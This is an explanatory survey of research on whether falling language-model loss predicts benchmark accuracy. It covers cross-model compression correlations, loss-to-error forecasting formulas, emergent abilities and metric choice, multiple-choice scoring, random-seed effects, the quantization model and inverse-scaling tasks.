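Comparing models from different developers is a harder test because their training data and tokenizers differ. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public base models, including ones from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. It measured loss in bits per character, which works like bits per byte, on three collections of roughly 100 to 130 million characters each. The texts dated from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. Every model had the same context length, 1,900 tokens, because a longer context makes prediction easier.

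Huang and colleagues then fitted a straight line to average benchmark scores in each area. The last column of the table shows how far a model's score typically was from the line.

| Area | Text used to measure loss | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
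| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |
| All three | Average of the above | 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 points |

The 19 general-purpose models ranged from 0.527 to 0.649 bits per character on web pages, and their average scores on knowledge and common sense ranged from 47.9% to 63.2%. On the line through these points, the average score falls by about 1.4 percentage points for every extra 0.01 bits per character. Bits per character is enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models of similar strength. Meta's Llama-2 70B had 0.527 bits per character and Mistral's Mixtral had 0.559. The line predicts that Llama-2 would score more than four points higher, but the two models scored 63.1% and 63.2%.

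Training on benchmark questions can raise a model's accuracy above what its loss predicts. The mathematics row leaves out Alibaba's three Qwen models, which scored well above the line. Qwen-72B averaged 58.1% with a loss of 0.415 bits per character, while Llemma-34B, a model specialised in mathematics, averaged 42.3% with a loss of 0.416. Huang and colleagues excluded the Qwen models because they gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in two of the benchmarks, which suggests they had seen the questions in training. This is a good reason that doesn't depend on the scores, but the exclusion also makes the fit look better.

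In coding, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B scored 32.0% and the much larger Falcon-40B only 20.7%, though their losses were again almost equal (0.316 and 0.320). Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had used private training data resembling the benchmarks, but had no reliable way to check.

The correlation between loss and accuracy also depends on the format of the questions. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues showed the models only the question and compared the probabilities of the answer texts. When they switched to the usual format, which shows all the options, Yi-34B rose from 55.0% to 76.4% and Falcon-7B fell from 41.9% to 27.7%, although their losses were unchanged. The correlation across models became much weaker.

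### Forecasting average error from loss

Xia, Du and Huang and their colleagues described existing models, whereas Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) made forecasts in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, which draw largely or entirely on web pages. Most of the models were small, with up to 411 million parameters, and were trained on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They aimed to predict the results of two of the largest runs from a handful of small ones. One target had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, close to the best split of compute between the two. The other was heavily over-trained, with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens.

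To predict loss, Gadre and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula with its two exponents set equal, rewritten in terms of compute $C$ and tokens per parameter $M$. For models trained on RedPajama and tested on held-out C4 text, the fit was

$$L = 1.84 + \left(212\,M^{0.136} + 367\,M^{-0.136}\right)C^{-0.136}$$

A scaling law fitted to five small runs predicted the loss of two target runs to within 0.7%. Together, the small runs used about 1/300 of the compute of a target run.

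They then linked loss to the average error, the share of wrong answers averaged over 17 tasks. They had picked these tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance on them by ten percentage points. The formula is

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error that very poor models approach, and $k$ and $\gamma$ determine how far and how fast the error drops below it as the loss falls. Since perplexity is $e^L$, the same formula is a power law in perplexity, $\epsilon - k \cdot \text{PP}^{-\gamma}$. For RedPajama the fitted values were

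$$\text{Err}(L) = 0.857 - 2.21\,e^{-0.715L}$$

The curve gets steeper as the loss falls, so equal reductions in loss produce larger gains for better models. The table compares a loss of 4.0, roughly that of a 79-million-parameter model in this study, with a loss of 2.5, close to that of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The last column uses the loss formula at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Fall in loss | Average error | Gain | Compute needed |
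|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 3.9 | 73.0% to 72.1% | 0.9 points | 1.4 times as much |
| 2.5 to 2.4 | 48.7% to 46.0% | 2.7 points | 3.3 times as much |

A 0.1 drop in loss raises accuracy almost three times as much at the lower loss as at the higher one, but it also takes far more compute. Doubling compute raises accuracy by fairly similar amounts, 1.9 points from the higher loss and 1.6 from the lower.

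The formulas also imply that no amount of scaling on RedPajama could bring the average error below about 26%, because they put the lowest possible loss at 1.84. This limit is not very reliable, because fitted values of this irreducible loss are so uncertain.

Researchers can forecast the large model's average error before training it by putting the predicted loss into the error formula. For the 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model, the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error, or about 0.02 percentage points. For the over-trained model, it was off by 3.6%, or nearly two percentage points. The 0.05% result must be partly luck, since the same procedure missed by 2.94% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RefinedWeb.

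Forecasting benchmark error took more compute than forecasting loss. Gadre and colleagues had to add a 1.4-billion-parameter run, which used about nine-tenths of the compute for the fit. As a result, the target runs used only about 20 times as much compute as the runs behind the forecast. Without the extra run, the forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 10.64% instead of 0.05% on RedPajama and by 15.79% instead of 2.94% on RefinedWeb, though on C4 the gap grew only from 0.14% to 0.42%. A plausible reason is that the smaller models lie on the flatter part of the curve, where a small error in the fitted slope becomes a large one further along.

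### Repeated and paraphrased training data

Gadre and colleagues trained on fresh text, but developers are starting to run short of it. They can train on the same text several times or have a language model paraphrase it, but either method might lower the loss without improving abilities as much. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested both methods in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They combined between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens with up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. The paraphrases included question-and-answer pages and tables, so they could differ a lot in style from the originals.

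Qin and colleagues plotted mean accuracy on five benchmarks against bits per byte on held-out text, and all the runs fell on one curve. A model that reached a given loss by repeating its training data scored about the same as one that reached it with paraphrases or more fresh text. This also held for each benchmark separately. Qin and colleagues concluded that validation loss is enough to predict downstream ability, regardless of the training setting.

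Qin and colleagues have weaker evidence for harder tasks. Their small models score near zero on GSM8K, TriviaQA and the programming benchmark HumanEval, so they instead measured the models' loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte. These results also fell on one curve, but they show only that loss on general text predicts loss on correct answers, not that it predicts how many problems a model will solve.

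### Conditions the results share

Most of the strong results are for averages over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues also forecast error on individual tasks for their 6.9-billion-parameter models, but much less accurately. The table shows the gap between predicted and true error as a percentage of the true error.

| Training set | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
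|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

A forecast of average benchmark accuracy can be close even when the forecasts for individual tasks are not, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Averaging also hides differences in the shape of the curves. Among the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues plotted, some improved smoothly as loss fell, some jumped, and some stayed near chance, but their forecast for the average of all 46 was within 3%. Xia and colleagues also saw much larger fluctuations in single tasks than in the average of their 74 tasks.

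Except for Huang and colleagues' comparison, the results also depend on a shared source of training data. Gadre and colleagues had to fit the error formula again for each dataset. At a loss of 2.5 on C4 text, their formulas give an average task error of 48.7% for models trained on RedPajama and 53.6% for models trained on C4. The models trained on C4 had seen the same kind of text that was used to measure loss, which lowered their loss without a matching improvement on the tasks. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld had found the same problem with varied models in speech recognition. Huang and colleagues got a good fit across models from different developers partly by choosing text to suit each group of benchmarks. The fit was much weaker when they used code to predict knowledge scores, or web pages to predict mathematics scores.

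The range of scales was limited too, especially in the one study that forecast accuracy. Gadre and colleagues' largest run by compute used about one-eightieth as much as Chinchilla, and their models scored close to chance on MMLU, which they left out of the 17 tasks. Huang and colleagues compared only well-trained models and warned that the linear relation might not hold for models that had not yet acquired the abilities being tested. The relation also weakened at high scores. Of the five knowledge and common-sense benchmarks, HellaSwag had the weakest correlation with loss, at −0.881, which Huang and colleagues attributed to saturation. Many of the models had already passed 80%, which left little room for a lower loss to raise the score.

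## Why can accuracy stay flat or jump while loss falls smoothly?

Accuracy changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right, whereas loss falls with every small gain in the probability of the right answer. A model can therefore improve at a task for a long time while its score stays at chance, then seem to acquire the ability all at once. This explains many sudden jumps in benchmark scores, but not all, because some abilities appear abruptly even when researchers measure the probability of the right answer.

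### Emergent abilities

Such a jump is usually called emergence, after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As models grow, the score stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the small models doesn't predict the rise. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion.

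Accuracy that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. On the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance. They suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design, 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

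Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly with scale on 58 tasks and jumped on 67. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 had no clear trend, too few questions or some other problem. The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it was smaller and used less compute, and better training data may be one reason.

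Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. On all six, the loss was already falling among the models that scored at chance.

### When every token has to be right

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10 tokens long and only an exact match counts. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

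| Probability of each right token | Loss per token, in nats | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by more than going from 0.8 to 0.9, but the first step adds half a percentage point to accuracy and the second adds 24. For an answer of $n$ tokens with a loss of $L$ per token,

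$$\text{accuracy} = p^{n} = e^{-nL}$$

With ten tokens, every 0.1-nat fall in loss therefore multiplies accuracy by about 2.7. An accuracy of 0.1% rises to 0.3%, which is hard to notice, while an accuracy of 30% rises to 82%. The negative logarithm of accuracy is $nL$, which falls as smoothly as the loss. This helps explain why OpenAI used the logarithm of success rates to forecast GPT-4's programming ability.

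*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this arithmetic explains many reported jumps. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the paper acknowledged is not really true, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

They also blamed small test sets and gaps between model sizes. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it seem to lack the ability entirely. And if researchers test only a few large models, a gradual rise in accuracy from one model size to the next can look like a jump.

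### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. Scores on this measure improved smoothly with size.

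A larger set of test problems showed that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. These are good tests, but the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one, so they can't show what happens between those two sizes.

For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. Over 92% of the hand-labelled jumps came from two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because measures that BIG-Bench uses often would account for many of the jumps anyway.

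They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On three tasks where models write their own answers, scores still jumped under measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference. But BLEU scores can also change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that standard BLEU gives a perfect three-word answer a score of zero, because the answer contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, a slight increase in errors per token made BLEU fall sharply.

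Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities came from the choice of measure, not that language models cannot have such abilities. A jump in accuracy can still matter when a smoother measure shows gradual improvement, because someone who needs the sum of two numbers has little use for an answer with one wrong digit.

### Why wrong options matter in multiple choice

A multiple-choice question doesn't require the model to write out an exact answer, so multiplying token probabilities can't explain jumps on benchmarks such as MMLU. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in how a program turns a model's probabilities into a score.

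The loss on the answer depends only on the probability the model gives the right option out of everything it could produce next. To score the question, the program keeps only the listed options, divides each one's probability by their total, and checks whether the right option has the largest share.

The table follows one four-option question through these steps for three models of increasing size, with invented probabilities.

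| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the right option, in nats | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Right option's share among the four | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Result | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

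The loss falls steadily, but the correct option's share of the probability among the answer options doesn't change at first, and the model's answer goes from correct to wrong and back. If the correct option has a 40% share, the model answers correctly when the other 60% is spread evenly over the wrong options, but incorrectly when it is all on one of them. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf made much the same point about speech recognisers in 1999.

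To measure the effect, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' results correlated with training compute, first using the log-probability of the right answer and then after each step in converting it to a right-or-wrong score. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used log-probability. Only about 40% did after they restricted the probabilities to the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

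The probability of the wrong options also tends to rise with compute. For example, a model that has learned that the answer to a question is a planet will make every planet more likely. If the probabilities of all four options rise in proportion, the loss on the right one falls, but its share of their total probability, and therefore the accuracy, doesn't change. Wei and colleagues saw something similar on three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at about the scale where accuracy rose.

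These shifts don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was probable enough to compete with the right answer. A forecaster would therefore need to know how much probability each wrong option will get on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend for every wrong option, but left open whether this would work. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

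### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval also appeared when they used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option.

This seems to conflict with another result from the 2023 mirage paper, that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score improved even before the threshold, but they explained how this can happen without the model learning anything about the subject.

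Consider a model that knows nothing about a four-option question. If it puts all its probability on one option at random, its score is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. If it gives each option 25%, its score is

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned something about the answers, and Du and colleagues saw no such scores at losses above their threshold. So the Brier score can improve smoothly even when an ability has a real threshold, although all-or-nothing scoring can also make a threshold appear where there is none. The Brier score also doesn't make performance on individual questions easier to forecast. In tests by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, it correlated with compute no better than the correct option's share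 of the probability did.

Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have. Under this definition, a small model trained on more text can have the same ability as a larger one. Results from models whose loss is still above the threshold can't be used to find where the threshold is.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also rejects the idea that the choice of measure explains every discontinuity. It lists modular arithmetic and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet among the tasks where discontinuities remain.

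### Why the same model can succeed or fail by chance

Most scaling charts show one training run per model size. Repeating a run with a different random seed changes the model's initial parameters and can change the order of the training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the seed barely affects the loss. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the seed can determine whether a model has an ability.

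In one study, researchers trained small transformers on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. They used 250 seeds for a second task, counting. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs solving the longer problems well and others failing. Depending on the seeds, a chart with one run per size could show either a steady improvement or a sudden jump.

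The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average score changed gradually. For example, if 30% of runs at some size score 90% and the rest score 5%, the average is about 31%, although no run scores near that. As the share of successful runs grows, the average rises smoothly, while each run still either succeeds or fails.

There was also a real minimum size for learning the skill. Models with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, never solved the longer addition problems. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that controls how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one.) Above this minimum, a model could learn the skill but was not yet likely to, so a typical run succeeded only at a larger size.

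Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters. They replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the clusters remained.

Training hundreds of large models would have cost too much, so for MMLU they took Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each. The table shows the results for the 500-million-parameter version.

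| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or above for all |

With 10% MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had no failing cluster. In the smaller version, the loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss had only one peak, so it did not show that the models had split into two groups.

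These experiments are very different from ordinary pretraining. The MMLU runs started from a trained model, and the models near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, which is different from lacking the knowledge. Still, this failure suggests that part of the jump on MMLU comes from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The results also mean that forecasters need more than one run per size, because they have to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

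In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar randomness in models pretrained from scratch on ordinary text. They examined ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The timing also varied between seeds, with larger models learning earlier on average. In the run they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000.

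The jump seems to come from changes in the attention heads. For this task, one head has to attend to the previous token, and another has to find the matching place in the earlier sequence and copy what followed. The model needs both, which may be why learning only part of the method helps so little. To test whether the heads were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before a jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the improvement without more training. The tasks were simple and the models had under a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether more advanced abilities arise in the same way.

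### How many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the total loss can fall smoothly even if models learn individual skills abruptly, because a model learns a vast number of skills and each has a tiny effect on the total.

The model assumes that predicting text requires separate facts and skills, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. It also assumes that networks learn the most frequently needed quanta first, and that how often quanta are needed follows a power law, with the $k$-th most common quantum needed for a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of tokens.

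In the simplest version, every token depends on one quantum. The loss on a token is $b$ before the network has learned that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size. The result is a power law in the number of parameters with exponent $\alpha$ and an irreducible loss of $a$, the same shape as the size term in the Chinchilla formula.

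Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which means that doubling the number of quanta removes only 5.6% of the loss above the floor. The effect of a single skill on the total loss would be too small to see. If a skill lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in a million, learning it reduces the average loss by 0.000003 nats. Kaplan and colleagues' runs varied by 0.02 nats from seed to seed, which is thousands of times more. The model's score on a benchmark of problems that need this skill could still rise from chance to a high level.

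To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each, a network received a string of 100 bits and had to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Extra bits identified the subtask, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The networks learned the subtasks at different times, roughly in order of frequency.

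The evidence from real language models is much weaker. The researchers recorded Pythia's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the quantization model if most tokens depend on several quanta, but a gradual process with no separate quanta would produce the same pattern. With only one run per size, even the sudden drops could have been noise.

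Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta and check their frequencies. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Subtracting 1 from the absolute value of this exponent gives $\alpha$, so the measurement is compatible with any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes the whole range reported for language models.

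The quantization model also predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, because rare quanta need a lot of text before enough examples appear. If the parameter exponent is $\alpha$, the data exponent should be $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 gives a data exponent of 0.25, close to their 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 gives 0.071, but they measured 0.095, which is higher than their parameter exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and offers a variant in which the two are equal.

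Baherwani and colleagues regard their randomly timed jumps as support for the quantization model. But a jump on a task need not mean that the network learned one new skill, because several partial gains arriving together would look the same, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out. Michaud and colleagues themselves said that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

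If the quantization model is right, a loss forecast can be used to predict how many skills a model will have but not which ones. The shape of a benchmark curve would depend on when the model learns the relevant skills. Accuracy would jump on a task that needs a single skill, or several learned at about the same time, and would improve steadily on a task that draws on skills spread across the whole order of learning. Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but they didn't try it. Zhao and colleagues' results make such forecasts harder, because two runs of the same size on the same data can differ in which skills they learn. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how often an ability would help could give only the probability that a particular run will have it.

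## For how many tasks does falling loss fail to predict accuracy?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that accuracy did not follow loss predictably on 28 of 46 tasks. On the other 18 (39%), accuracy rose steadily as loss fell. The paper reexamines, task by task, the published results of Gadre and colleagues, who had forecast average error from loss. These shares depend heavily on which tasks and models are sampled, but the irregular tasks include popular benchmarks, so they aren't rare exceptions.

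### Six kinds of curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho tested each task by fitting the formula that Gadre and colleagues had used for average error. In that formula, accuracy always rises as loss falls, and at an increasing rate. So no choice of constants can describe a task where accuracy declines, or one where it jumps and then levels off.

Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by looking at the plots, using informal definitions so that the result wouldn't depend on one particular formula.

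| Class | What accuracy does as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, with little scatter around the trend | ARC-Easy (the easier science questions) |
| Inverse | Falls | Resisting Correction (copying a sentence that contains an error) |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) |
| Noisy | Rises, but with wide scatter | Likely for any test as short as Novel Concepts (32 questions) |
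| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | MathQA (math word problems) |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, jumps, then levels off | CS algorithms (computer-science problems from BIG-Bench) |

Lourie, Hu and Cho describe CommonsenseQA as nonmonotonic. The examples for the predictable, trendless and breakthrough classes come from Gadre and colleagues, who noted that ARC-Easy follows their curve, MathQA stays around chance and CS algorithms rises in a step. Resisting Correction comes from a contest for inverse tasks, described below, and was not among the 46 tasks.

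The share was even lower, at 28%, among the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had sorted for their paper on emergence.

### How far to trust the 39% figure

Many of the irregular curves probably come from models that were guessing. On 29 of the 46 tasks, no model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. But guessing doesn't explain the irregular curves for CommonsenseQA and CS algorithms, which are among the 17 tasks on which a model of that size did beat chance by that margin.

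The models were also small. Gadre and colleagues trained about 35 models on each of their three datasets, and only three models per dataset had more than 411 million parameters. Each curve therefore has very few points at the low-loss end, and each point comes from a single training run. MathQA might well show a clear trend in larger models.

A flat line from small models is weak evidence that loss and accuracy are unrelated on a task. But a developer who has only small models can't use a flat line to forecast a large model's accuracy, whatever made it flat, so for that purpose the task still belongs in the count.

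Some of the tests are too short to show a trend clearly. Fifteen of the 46 have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy on a 32-question test has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, which would hide most of the differences between neighbouring models.

The percentage is also uncertain. The 46 tasks aren't a random sample of all tasks, since MMLU and HellaSwag each appear twice with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. Even if they were, the 95% range for the predictable share would run from about 25% to 53%. Because the sorting was informal, other researchers might classify some tasks differently, as Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge.

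They also warn that their data comes from only two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They limit their conclusion to current practice and compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. Better ways of measuring ability and fitting curves might make more tasks predictable. Some researchers already bypass loss. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, predict accuracy directly from the scale of training. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which lists many such attempts, still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

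### When the same task gives different curves

The relation between loss and accuracy can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss, even when the models and their answers stay the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. They measured loss on C4's web text and then on code in 100 programming languages. For each text, the table shows which training set seemed to give higher accuracy at the same loss.

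| Task | Loss measured on web text | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4, by a wide margin |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation) | RedPajama | C4 |

For CoQA, the choice of text reverses the ranking. For HellaSwag, it creates a gap where there was none.

A likely explanation is that C4 contains little code, so models trained on it are bad at predicting code. A C4 model with the same loss on code as a RedPajama model is probably larger or trained for longer, which also helps it on tasks unrelated to code. Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that developers can't choose between training sets by comparing validation losses or task forecasts based on those losses.

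They also checked whether a task's curve keeps its shape when another team trains and tests the models. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in DataDecide, a project by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie, Hu and Cho took 200 of its checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on C4 text to put both projects on the same scale. They found different trends on three of the ten tasks:

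- On MMLU, accuracy rose in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
- On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the DataDecide models showed no trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho put this down to a narrow range of losses, because a trend was visible over the wider range in the other project.
- On CommonsenseQA, accuracy followed a clean curve in DataDecide but was nonmonotonic in the other project.

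The two projects' results really conflict only on CommonsenseQA, and even there the tests weren't identical. The software that Gadre and colleagues used gave fewer answer options, so guessing would score higher. The two projects' software also differed in the wording of prompts, the number of solved examples and how it presented the options. Such details can change scores a great deal, as they did in Huang and colleagues' comparison of public models. A forecast of accuracy therefore applies to one version of a test, and a developer who changes the format has to fit the curve again.

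Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded SIQA, one of the ten shared tasks, from their analysis because an early version of the testing software had incorrect answer labels for it.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Wrong labels can make better models look worse, but better models also score worse on some correctly labelled tasks. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which models perform worse as their training loss falls. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Some of these models were private, so entrants couldn't tailor examples to them.

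Eleven tasks won third prizes. None met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize.

McKenzie and colleagues noted that a true-or-false quiz with its labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling, so they checked the labels by paying people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task. The answers matched the labels at least 98% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the decline either, because ten of the eleven tasks used the negative logarithm of the right option's share of probability among the listed options, which changes gradually.

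On some of these tasks, larger models do worse because of knowledge that helps them predict ordinary text. In Resisting Correction, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including errors such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the error, but larger ones correct it more often. "Priors" is the better prediction in almost all other text, so learning to expect it lowers the loss. In Memo Trap, the model has to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently, and in Redefine it has to answer questions in which, for example, π stands for 462.

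Training can also teach a model to repeat people's mistakes, because a model that predicts a common mistake has a lower loss on text that contains it. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this happens on Modus Tollens, which tests whether a model can infer that P is false when P implies Q and Q is false. On TruthfulQA, which was not part of the contest, larger models are similarly more likely to choose popular misconceptions over facts, as *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) describes.

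Other tasks contain an easier problem that a model can solve instead of the intended one. NeQA, for example, inserts "not" into ordinary questions, so a model that answers the original question gives the wrong answer. In Hindsight Neglect, the task that GPT-4 unexpectedly solved, the worked examples in the prompt are misleading. Good bets win and bad bets lose in all of them, so judging a bet by its outcome gives the right answer for every example but the wrong one for the final question.

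Some of these declines reverse in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the winning tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times as much training compute as the contest had covered. Only four of the eleven tasks still got steadily worse with scale. On average, the scores of Google's PaLM models fell and then rose.

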